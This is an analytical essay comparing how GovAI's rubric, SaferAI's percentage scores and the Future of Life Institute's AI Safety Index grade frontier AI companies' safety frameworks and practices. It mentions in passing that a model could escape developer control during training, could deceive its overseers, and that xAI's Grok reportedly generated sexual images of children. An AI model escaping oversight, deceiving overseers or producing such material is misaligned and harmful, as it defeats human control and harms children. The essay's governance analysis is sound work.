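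Only auditors can see inside the company. Homewood and colleagues sort the material auditors might use into four kinds. In the Larch case, structural information, such as an organisation chart, would show whom the testers report to. Procedural information, such as internal reports, would show when they received the model. Operational information, from sources such as staff interviews, might show whether anyone felt able to object to a launch. Technical information, such as monitoring systems and code, would show whether the filters were running on the day.

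Suppose auditors find that the testers get each finished model four days before its launch date and have to ask the product team for a version without refusals. The head of product's bonus depends on launching on time. The auditors also find that Larch already watches accounts for suspicious behaviour and bans some users, although its framework doesn't mention this.

| Criterion | Grade from the text | Grade after the audit | Reason for the change |
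|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | D | D | |
| Robustness | E | D | Account monitoring adds a second layer |
| Feasibility | B | C | Four days is too short for the promised tests |
| Compliance | D | F | The decision-maker's bonus depends on the launch |
| Empowerment | Unknown | E | Testers depend on the product team for access |
| Transparency | C | C | |
| External scrutiny | F | C | An audit has now taken place |

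The audit changes all three grades for adherence but not those for credibility and transparency. The robustness grade improves because Larch has a safeguard that it never wrote down, so an audit can raise a grade as well as lower one.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its implementation would control the risk. Auditors who applied the whole GovAI rubric would have to do both. For a compliance review, they could turn the framework into a list of controls and check each one, or into a set of processes and judge how mature each one is. They could do either without knowing whether doubling a novice's score is the right threshold, so a company could pass with a framework as weak as Larch's. Anthropic and G42 had committed to compliance reviews by May 2025.

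Audits also vary in depth. In the minimalist version that Homewood and colleagues describe, one of the big accounting firms consults only structural sources, and the company publicly acknowledges that the review happened. Larch could then advertise an outside review even though the reviewers had seen little evidence on most of the nine adherence indicators. In the most thorough version, reviewers examine all four kinds of information every year and the company publishes a summary report.

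Deeper access has drawbacks. Reviewers who learn how a company protects its model weights become a security risk themselves, and Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Staff may censor themselves in interviews, and wrongly passing a company could create a false sense of security. But Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, so a review may improve adherence as well as measure it.

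### Six limitations

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge six limitations, most of which follow from asking graders for judgement where METR asks them to find a passage.

Graders can't measure the criteria objectively. No test measures credibility, and nobody can check a grade against catastrophes that haven't happened. Written reasons help because they let readers see whether a D is based on biology or on a general distrust of the company. Grading also requires expertise in AI safety, which relatively few people have, and quite a few of them have worked for the companies they would be grading. A panel drawn from several fields and sources of funding would partly help, though its members' grades would probably vary more.

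The boundaries between the six letter grades are vague too. A pass/fail scale would give graders fewer borderline cases to argue about. But it would also give a company no credit for moving from poor to mediocre, and the rubric is meant to encourage companies to compete over improvements of that size.

The criteria may not be exhaustive. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that a company's safeguards are less effective if other companies don't adopt comparable ones, and none of the seven criteria directly covers this. A later edition could add one that does, though this would give graders more work.

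A company also can't tell from a low grade what to do next. Stelling and colleagues make this complaint about high-level criteria, giving robustness as an example of one that doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it. Graders could add recommendations. Larch's would be easy to write, because adding a safety margin and moving the final decision away from the head of product are obvious steps. It is harder to say how to raise a B for credibility to an A.

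Finally, the rubric has no weights. Any weights would currently be guesses, which is a reason to publish the seven grades side by side and let readers decide which ones matter to them.

### A proposal that graders have not taken up

Two years after GovAI published the rubric, nobody appears to have graded a company with it. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues described it as proposed but not applied, and Zhu's September 2026 review of the field still lists it as a proposal.

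The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has since given letter grades to the safety policies that followed the Seoul summit, and its highest was a B- for Anthropic, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also gives letter grades, in six domains of its own.

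The most likely reason for the neglect is practical. A group with only public documents can grade effectiveness and transparency fairly well, but it would have to leave much of adherence blank, and adherence is the largest part of the rubric. A group with inside access needs the company's permission, which the company has little reason to give when the grade might be poor.

Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that score well on their 65 criteria to do well on higher-level rubrics like this one too, but nobody has applied this rubric to test that. We also don't know how often two panels would give the same framework the same letter grade. For a checklist, METR's two readings of twelve frameworks allow a rough estimate of such agreement.

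## The case for scoring risk-management maturity

Graders who use GovAI's rubric have to work out for themselves what a company should do to keep risk acceptable. SaferAI instead starts from a list of practices that other dangerous industries already use, and scores a framework by how fully it commits the company to them. It has scored all twelve published frameworks, and none reached 35%.

### What other industries can teach

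Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, make the argument and describe the practices that SaferAI later turned into criteria. They criticize AI companies for writing their first safety frameworks largely without using the literature on risk management, and for departing from its norms without clearly saying why. They are most worried that the frameworks lack a well-defined limit on risk. Without one, a company can release a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, without its own rules ever requiring it to stop.

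Aviation has a numerical limit on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. An engineer can work backwards from that number to the reliability each part needs, and an inspector can check the calculation.

The nuclear industry contributes a way to estimate the chance of events that have rarely or never happened. Engineers draw event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and follow what could happen next, and fault trees, which start from the disaster and work back to the failures that would cause it. They then put a probability on each branch. Finance contributes rules about who oversees risk. Banks often have a board committee for risk, and internal auditors report to the board so that the managers they inspect can't silence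 them.

Campos and colleagues cite a review of risk-management standards by Raz and Hillson, who found that most industries share five steps: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and monitoring. Industries with very different hazards use much the same steps, which is some reason to think they would suit AI too.

Stelling and colleagues add that regulators, investors and campaigners may expect a safety framework to give them the kind of confidence that risk management gives them in those industries. They also think AI companies may need more foresight than airlines did, because other industries improved their safety by studying accidents, and a company whose model helped to cause a pandemic might not get the chance.

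### From a risk to a safeguard

Campos and colleagues propose a process that begins with identifying risks. For known risks, a company reviews the published literature and excludes a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. For unknown risks, it asks people inside and outside the company to explore the model without a fixed list of dangers to look for (open-ended red teaming). These testers might notice, for example, that a model can now read very long documents. An attacker could then give it specialist papers that it never saw in training, and earlier estimates of the biological risk would be too low.

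The company then models each risk by listing the steps that lead from the AI's abilities to the harm, as nuclear engineers do with event trees. One step might be a criminal group using the AI to find a security hole. Experts can estimate how likely each step is more easily than they can estimate the chance of the whole scenario.

Next, the company sets a risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues would like regulators to set it, but say companies should state their own until that happens. For cases where severity is hard to put into numbers, they give the example of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

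No one can measure that probability directly, so the company uses proxies. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the level of danger, usually a score on a test of the model's abilities. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks that get past them. The two are paired, so that if the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own.

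An invented example shows how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose 20 groups a year try to damage infrastructure with a model's help. Each would succeed with probability *p* without safeguards, and the safeguards independently stop a share *s* of the attempts. The chance of at least one success in a year is then 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *s*))^20. Keeping it below 10% requires *p*(1 − *s*) to be at most about 0.5%.

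If experts think that a model with a certain test score would give each group a 5% chance, the safeguards have to stop 90% of attempts. If the next model doubles the chance to 10%, they have to stop 95%. Any two of the tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards therefore determine the third. Campos and colleagues point out that companies have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice they can vary only the model's ability. A company that can stop only 80% of attempts has to keep the chance its model would give each group below 2.5%. If its model has already passed that point, it must pause development.

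The hard part is connecting a test score to *p*. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to make a crime group ten percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. Those tasks then become the test. They also give a fictional example of a finished pair, in which a score of 60% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, triggers a particular level of security. The aim is to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

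The company can divide its total risk tolerance among AI capabilities. It might accept more risk from coding, which could aid cyberattacks, if it expects coding to bring the most benefit.

### Treatment, monitoring and governance

Campos and colleagues sort safeguards into three kinds. Containment measures control who can access the model, for example by isolating the computers that store its weights. Deployment measures, such as filters and identity checks, limit what users can do with it. Assurance processes are meant to give positive evidence that a model capable of serious harm won't cause it. (GovAI uses "assurance" in a different sense.) One idea is to inspect a model's internal workings for signs of deception. When Campos and colleagues wrote, no one had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for a language model, so they ask companies for a credible plan to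 develop one.

Monitoring has to start before release, because a model could escape its developer's control during training. The company repeats its tests during training and after the model is in use. It also checks that the safeguards still meet their targets, and lets independent experts vet the testing methods.

Governance covers who does all this and who checks them. Each risk has an owner, a senior manager who is accountable for it. A separate chief risk officer advises and challenges the owners but makes none of the risk decisions, since someone who has to meet a launch date will find it hard to judge whether the launch is safe. The board oversees senior management, and auditors test whether the arrangement works. Staff need to be able to report problems without being punished, which aviation calls a "just culture".

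Campos and colleagues argue that most of this work can happen before the final training run, which should ease any fear that it would delay every model by months. Researchers can roughly predict a model's capabilities from the computing power they plan to use, so the company can see which thresholds the model is likely to cross and prepare safeguards early. Only the tests and the open-ended red teaming have to wait for the model.

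They acknowledge that the weakest point is showing that a given control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. Current methods can't do this rigorously, and researchers lack a detailed picture of how AI would cause harm in the real world, so nobody could defend the 5% in the invented example very well.

### Sixty-five criteria and a percentage scale

Stelling and colleagues divided the four components of this process into 65 criteria and scored each company on every one, for 780 scores in all. Identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance each count for a quarter of a company's total. The weights within each component are uneven. For example, decision-making counts for 25% of the governance score and transparency for 5%.

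Each criterion has a checklist. The checklist for known risks includes cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and automated AI research, and scorers also give credit for breaking loss of control into narrower risks, such as a model copying itself. They then place the text on a scale with seven fixed points.

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
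| 25% | Some evidence of thought, with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard in every respect |

The possible scores are closer together at the ends of the scale because the scorers thought separating nothing from almost nothing mattered more than making fine distinctions in the middle. The drawback is that a scorer who can't decide between "some evidence of thought" and "a structured approach" has to choose between scores 25 points apart.

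One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency between companies, and the team discussed differences until few remained. This probably removed many mistakes, but it also means readers can't tell from the final scores how much an independent second team's scores would have differed. SaferAI publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each score, more than 100,000 words in total, so readers can check individual decisions.

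SaferAI's 2024 ratings used all public documents, including research papers and the reports companies release with their models. For the later study, Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. They wanted to grade standing commitments, and a report on one model may describe something the company did only once. Anthropic, for example, published research on open-ended red teaming in 2022, but that doesn't show whether the company still does it. Large companies also publish more than small ones, so counting other documents would have given them an advantage.

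The change makes the comparison cleaner, but scores from 2024 and the later study don't measure the same thing, so a company's score may have fallen between them even if the company changed nothing.

SaferAI also has a stake in one of the results, because it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and G42's framework does contain specific promises, such as annual external audits. But a company that gets drafting help from its future graders is likely to cover the points they look for, so G42's score is weaker evidence than the others.

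### One criterion from text to score

One of the 65 criteria concerns how often a company tests its models. It follows Campos and colleagues, who ask companies to set the interval both by growth in the effective computing power used in training and by elapsed time. Elapsed time matters because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, by giving it tools or better instructions.

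Anthropic's two triggers, a fourfold rise in effective computing power and six months of improvements, cover both kinds of interval, and its policy got the only 100% on this criterion. Naver, with quarterly tests and a sixfold trigger, got 90%. Microsoft, which promised to test at least every six months, got 75%. G42 and Magic got 50%, Google DeepMind got 10%, and the other six got 0%.

Testing frequency has a small effect on the total. It is worth 25% of the capability testing score, which is 40% of the monitoring score, which is half of the treatment score, which is a quarter of the total. That makes it 1.25% of the total, so Anthropic's full mark contributed 1.25 points to its overall 34%. OpenAI scored zero on testing frequency and trails Anthropic by about one point overall. A sentence or two about testing intervals might have put OpenAI first, so it would be unwise to read much into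 the order of the top two.

The same criterion shows how this method differs from a checklist. METR counts OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as covering the timing and frequency of evaluations, while SaferAI gives them 0% because they don't commit to a regular schedule.

Not every criterion comes from aviation or nuclear power. Campos and colleagues cite Anthropic's own 2024 policy as the source for testing by computing power and by date. That may well be the best approach available, but Anthropic gets full marks partly because the criterion is based on its own policy.

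### What the scores show

The table gives each company's overall score and its score on each dimension.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
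| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

Anthropic's score of 34% falls between sparse detail and a structured approach with important gaps on SaferAI's scale. It is an average over criteria on which Anthropic scores from 0% to 100%, not the share of risk that Anthropic has removed. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious benchmark and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

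The peer ceiling is evidence against the complaint that the benchmark is unrealistic. Stelling and colleagues calculated it by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and adding these up using the same weights. A company that copied the best published provision for every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, without having to invent anything.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI scored highest. Amazon, for instance, devotes nearly three pages to securing its models and names the encryption standards it uses, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills.

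The ceiling may be too high, though. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models can promise more because they expect to have to do less. Naver loses little by giving its board the final say over dangerous models if it doesn't expect to build one soon. A company at the frontier might have to give up a lot to keep the same promise.

Individual scores are open to argument too. Stelling and colleagues write that no company gives a measurable target for how well its deployment safeguards should work, but xAI's limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 prohibited questions, which METR quotes, looks like one. xAI scored 0% on this criterion, perhaps because it doesn't tie the limit to a level of capability, which would be a defensible but harsh reading of the checklist.

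### Adoption or invention

The gap between the median and the ceiling is largest for governance, at 55 points, and smallest for analysis and evaluation, at 22. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because AI companies can copy the risk officers, risk committees and internal auditors that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had, whereas a mature method for estimating the risk from a frontier model may not exist yet and would have to be developed.

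The treatment scores fit this explanation. The ceiling is 74% for containment and 40% for deployment measures. Protecting model weights is largely ordinary computer security, a field with decades of practice, while stopping a chatbot from helping a determined attacker is a new problem.

Some companies also have strong governance provisions that most others lack. G42 scored 90% for its management committee devoted to AI risk, while nine companies scored 0%. Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median was 0%.

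Some of the governance gap may be a matter of paperwork. Campos and colleagues note that American law requires listed companies to have an audit committee. Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA are all listed in the United States, and they scored 0% on having internal auditors involved in AI governance. They have auditors, but their frameworks don't describe any role for them in AI risk, and a reader can't tell whether the auditors have no role or the framework omits it. Either way, a company could fix this fairly cheaply.

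The innovation half of the explanation is less convincing, since a low ceiling can also mean that no company has bothered. Campos and colleagues want companies to promise not to interfere with or suppress outside testers' findings. A company could make that promise in one sentence, without any new science, but all twelve scored 0% on it.

The same is true of searching for unknown risks, where no company scored above 10%. Researchers have published methods for open-ended red teaming, and OpenAI's first framework included a workstream for finding new categories of risk, though its current one does not. So an innovation problem explains part of the low scores for analysis but probably little of the low scores for identification.

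### Whether old standards fit a new technology

Risk-management standards come from industries where products change slowly, and there are good reasons to doubt that they suit AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards, including ISO 31000, its counterpart for AI, and the one for medical devices.

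The standards are often abstract, and even the AI standard predates general-purpose models. They also change slowly. ISO reviews a standard every five years, while Anthropic has published five versions of its policy since February 2026.

A deeper mismatch arises at the first step, when an organisation following the standards defines what its product is for and where people will use it. The maker of an insulin pump can do this in a page, but a company that releases a general-purpose model can't, because one customer may use the model to write poetry and another to search for security holes. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that companies could start with their own internal use of a model, where they know the setting, and learn about outside uses by monitoring them after release.

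The memo also credits the companies with ideas that the standards lack. Microsoft looks first for early signs of dangerous ability and runs a deeper assessment only if it finds them. Some frameworks provide for outsiders to test models, which the standards rarely mention. Others include plans to release a model in stages so that the rest of the world has time to prepare. A grader who used only the standards would give no marks for these practices.

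But the standards are also stronger in several ways. They require an organisation to justify its thresholds, state how certain it is, and translate test results into likelihood and severity. The frameworks mostly omit this information. For example, a reader can't tell whether a company's top threshold for biology represents the same amount of risk as its top threshold for AI research.

The complaint about abstraction mostly doesn't count against SaferAI's scores, because Campos and colleagues had already adapted the old methods to AI. Their criteria cover jailbreaks, tests at a model's full ability and theft of weights, and a company can tell what each one requires. Campos and others from SaferAI also co-wrote the memo, which concludes that the standards and the frameworks should each be improved with ideas from the other, so it isn't an attack on SaferAI.

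The borrowed approach is weakest at quantifying risk. The aviation industry can check its target of one catastrophe per billion flight hours against a very large number of flights, but an AI company has no such record for the disasters its framework covers. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because the pump doesn't respond to their precautions, whereas an attacker blocked by a filter will try another approach. Campos and colleagues admit that the link between thresholds and risk can't yet be shown rigorously. SaferAI nevertheless scores companies on whether they show it, so a bad score on that criterion means, at worst, that a company has failed to do something nobody can yet do.

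The case for borrowing from other industries is strongest for governance. Whether a chief risk officer should be independent of the people launching a product doesn't depend on how language models work, and the pressure to ship on time is the same for an aircraft as for an AI model. A company therefore has less excuse for scoring 12% on governance than for scoring 12% on analysis.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the difficulties at each stage of risk management into three kinds: problems that scientists haven't solved, conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, and cases where people agree on what to do but haven't done it. It leaves out governance to keep the project manageable. SaferAI's percentages combine all three kinds of difficulty. Linking a test score to a probability of disaster is an unsolved scientific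 problem, and the promise not to suppress outside findings is a case where people agree on what to do but haven't done it.

SaferAI's own criteria come from a paper published in February 2025 and will gradually fall behind the technology. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed so that a company's scores are comparable from one version of its framework to the next. But each time SaferAI updates the criteria, it will break the series of comparable scores, as it did when it stopped reading every public document after 2024.

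## The case for a company-wide index of safety domains

METR and SaferAI assess only a company's framework. This keeps their comparisons straightforward, but it leaves out whether the company tested its latest model properly, what harm its products have already caused, and whether an employee who notices a problem can safely report it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades all of these, with the framework as one of six domains.

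Three findings from the July 2026 edition show why a grader might want this wider view. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its models only after a period of broad internal use, which a reader of its framework probably wouldn't learn. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also cited reports that xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. xAI's framework covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so the company could probably have kept every promise in it while this was happening.

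A company-wide index can also check some of what a company says it will do in its framework against what it did. Using GovAI's rubric to grade whether a company adheres to its framework requires confidential access. An index uses weaker evidence, such as published test reports, news investigations and the company's own answers to questions, which makes it possible to grade companies twice a year.

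### Six domains and 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of the index in November 2024, covering six companies. The fourth and latest assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, 35 of them carried over from the previous edition.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, outside testing before release, rewards for finding flaws |
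| Current Harms | 9 | Four sets of safety benchmarks, protection against users retraining the safeguards away, watermarking, privacy, major incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, risk governance |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people, monitoring of models used internally, technical research, support for outside researchers |
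| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, openness and quality of the whistleblowing policy, the company's record with whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions and behaviour rules for models, voluntary agreements, incident reporting, warnings about extreme risk, lobbying on safety laws |

Risk Assessment covers only tests that companies have run on their current flagship models, not promises to test. Stated commitments mostly fall under Safety Frameworks, but Information Sharing also includes an indicator for signing the Seoul commitments, so signing can help a company in two domains.

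The institute chose companies by their positions on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and by whether they were still investing in frontier systems. It also required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Five of the nine companies have published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The other four are Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR and SaferAI examined, the index omits seven, including Microsoft and Amazon.

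### How evidence becomes a grade

The institute's staff gather the evidence from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. They also send each company a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Five companies answered in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. xAI didn't respond, though it had for earlier editions.

The survey is probably the institute's most distinctive source, because it can reveal facts that companies haven't published. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the previous edition, Cumming (2025) said that five leading companies had taken part for the first time and had given the public critical new information. The 2026 survey asked about each outside tester's financial and governance ties to the company, so that reviewers could judge how independent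 the testing was. Answering the survey is also an indicator under Information Sharing, so a company that ignores it loses credit there. Its silence also leaves gaps in the evidence for other domains.

Staff put the evidence into grading sheets, which define each indicator, explain why it matters and summarise what each company does. The sheets also quote related provisions from the EU's Code of Practice and from laws in California, New York and Illinois. The institute tells reviewers to treat these provisions as background, and they don't determine the grades. For the 2026 edition, staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and sent the sheets to seven reviewers that day.

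The institute picks the reviewers, so their standing is open to question, as it would be with any private grader. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise, gives every company one letter grade per domain, and can add written reasons.

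The grading scales set absolute standards, so a company doesn't get a better mark because its rivals are worse. Under Current Harms, for example, a B means that moderate failures are rare and serious harms are well controlled, while a D means that failures are frequent and serious harms are poorly controlled.

Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores, with equal weight, to get the overall score.

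Suppose a company has careful threat models, but nobody has the authority to stop a launch. One reviewer cares most about identifying risks and gives the company's framework a B, worth 3.0. Another cares most about governance and gives it a D, worth 1.0. The average is 2.0, a C. The company would also get a C if both reviewers thought it mediocre at everything. The institute publishes some of the reviewers' comments without names but keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't always tell which happened. With SaferAI's method, a reader can look up the score for each criterion and the quotation behind it.

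There is a reasonable argument for letting reviewers choose the weights. Nobody knows the right ones, and an average of several experts' judgements depends less on any one person's guess than SaferAI's fixed weights do. The institute acknowledges that this freedom conflicts with consistent grading across reviewers and domains.

### The Summer 2026 grades

No company scored above a C+ overall.

| Company | Overall | Score | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
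|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | D- |
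| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and credited the company for having a Responsible Scaling Officer and commissioning outside reviews of its compliance. They praised Google DeepMind for matching its thresholds to RAND's security levels. They credited Meta with strong threat modelling, but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate and noted that its board has no power over deployment. xAI's framework had some useful thresholds but almost nothing on governance.

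The panel also criticized most of the frameworks. Thresholds are rarely numerical, so outsiders have little to check, and few companies give anyone independent the power to stop a release. It also objected to several companies weakening their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding.

The domain grades are more informative than the overall ones. Compared with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Anthropic's overall score barely moved, from 2.67 to 2.66, but all six of its domain grades changed. Four rose, including Safety Frameworks, which went from C+ to B-, while Risk Assessment and Information Sharing fell.

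A small change in the overall score can also change the letter grade. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, because a C+ starts at 2.3. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, lowering about four of OpenAI's 42 grades by one step would have been enough to cause the drop. The results chapter of the Future of Life Institute's report still lists OpenAI with a C+, next to a score of 2.28. The drop to a C is not evidence that OpenAI became less safe.

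Larger score changes are harder to dismiss. xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek from 1.02 to 0.47, while Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32. Some of this may be due to changes in the index, since the institute added a reviewer, Robert Trager, and two indicators on incidents and military use. But those indicators affect only the Current Harms domain, where xAI already had an F in the winter edition, and xAI's scores fell in four other domains.

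### What the index takes from SaferAI

The four indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, and the institute states that it follows SaferAI's taxonomy. Its reliance on SaferAI's scores has changed between editions.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an indicator file on risk identification with percentage scores for five companies. Meta got 33%, Anthropic 28%, OpenAI 27%, Google DeepMind 17% and xAI 5%. The scores almost certainly came from SaferAI, though the file doesn't mention it. The file gives risk identification a quarter of the total weight, as SaferAI does, and its criteria include a promise not to interfere with outside testers' findings. All five companies scored zero on that criterion, as did all twelve that Stelling and colleagues later scored.

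Reviewers who saw those percentages would probably have stayed fairly close to them. A reviewer who reads a figure of 5% for xAI can disagree with it, but will find it difficult to form an independent estimate.

The 2026 sheets on identifying, analysing and treating risk contain no percentages. They summarise what each framework provides, with page references, under headings such as "Setting a Risk Tolerance" that still follow SaferAI's structure. SaferAI also gave the Future of Life Institute its underlying evidence, which staff used to prepare the sheets. The institute's own reviewers do all the scoring.

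SaferAI therefore has a large influence on what reviewers look at in this domain, though the reviewers decide how good it is. The two schemes' results are thus only partly independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. A practice that SaferAI's criteria leave out is also likely to be missing from both schemes.

The two assessments cover different documents. The index's reviewers had version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, while Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2. The reviewers also had Anthropic's compliance framework, which covers cyberattacks. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so a grader who reads only the policy could mark Anthropic down for a gap that the compliance framework fills.

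Domains other than Safety Frameworks also rely on outside work. The institute takes its benchmark results from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the Center for AI Safety and the TrustLLM project, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative helped it analyse whistleblowing policies. This gives reviewers specialist evidence that a small staff couldn't produce, but any mistakes or gaps in that evidence carry over into the grades.

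### Grades for companies without a framework

Although they have no published framework, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- for Safety Frameworks. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

For these companies, staff filled the sheets with broader commitments the companies had signed. The three Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments published by a research body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments. The sheets label these entries as for reference only. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic, but according to the institute they still raised the companies' scores somewhat.

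The signatures can't explain why Z.ai and Alibaba did better than DeepSeek, because all three signed the same document and share one entry in the sheets on identifying, analysing and treating risk. The institute attributes the difference to the dedicated safety teams at Z.ai and Alibaba, which reviewers recognised. A safety team is good to have, but it isn't a framework, so the D- is partly a grade for the company's organisation, although the heading suggests it grades a document.

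Alibaba's Safety Frameworks grade also changed without a framework, rising from an F in the winter edition to a D- in the summer one. Alibaba signed its commitments by July 2025, before either edition, so the rise must have another cause. Reviewers may have learned more about its safety staff, or the new panel may have been a little more generous.

The institute also gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain. Chinese companies are subject to binding national rules on algorithms and generated content, and in practice regulators use official standards to judge compliance. American companies more often publish voluntary promises. The institute thinks it isn't obvious whether a company is more likely to respect a draft standard from its government or a policy it wrote itself. Without the summary, reviewers might treat the lack of a published policy as proof that a company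 has no safeguards.

But the background can also raise the grade of a company that has done little to earn it. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect the regulatory environment rather than the companies' leadership on safety. Chinese rules also do little about the risks that frameworks cover. The institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks.

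Grading these companies still has advantages over leaving them out. A scheme that covers only published frameworks rewards a developer for not publishing one, since it can't get a bad mark. The index gives DeepSeek an F for publishing no framework and shows it next to its competitors' grades. Alternatively, the index could record "no framework" in place of a grade and use the other five domains to cover everything else. Readers could then see at once whether a D- was for a weak framework or for none.

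### What breadth costs

Because the six domains have equal weight, a company's framework counts for only a sixth of its overall grade. If Mistral published a framework that earned a 4.0 (an A) and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise from 0.33 to about 1.0, roughly a D. Equal weighting might be right for someone choosing a company to buy from or work for, but someone worried mainly about a pandemic or an AI system escaping control would probably want the framework and the dangerous-capability tests to count for more than watermarking and user privacy.

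Scoring more domains also changes the companies' order surprisingly little. The nine rank the same on frameworks alone as they do overall, except that xAI falls from fifth on frameworks to seventh overall, below Z.ai and Alibaba. Most or all of that gap comes from its F for Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba each have a C-. The rankings could be similar because careful companies tend to be careful about everything, or because reviewers who think well of a company in one domain grade it more generously in the next. Outsiders can't separate these explanations because individual reviewers' grades are confidential.

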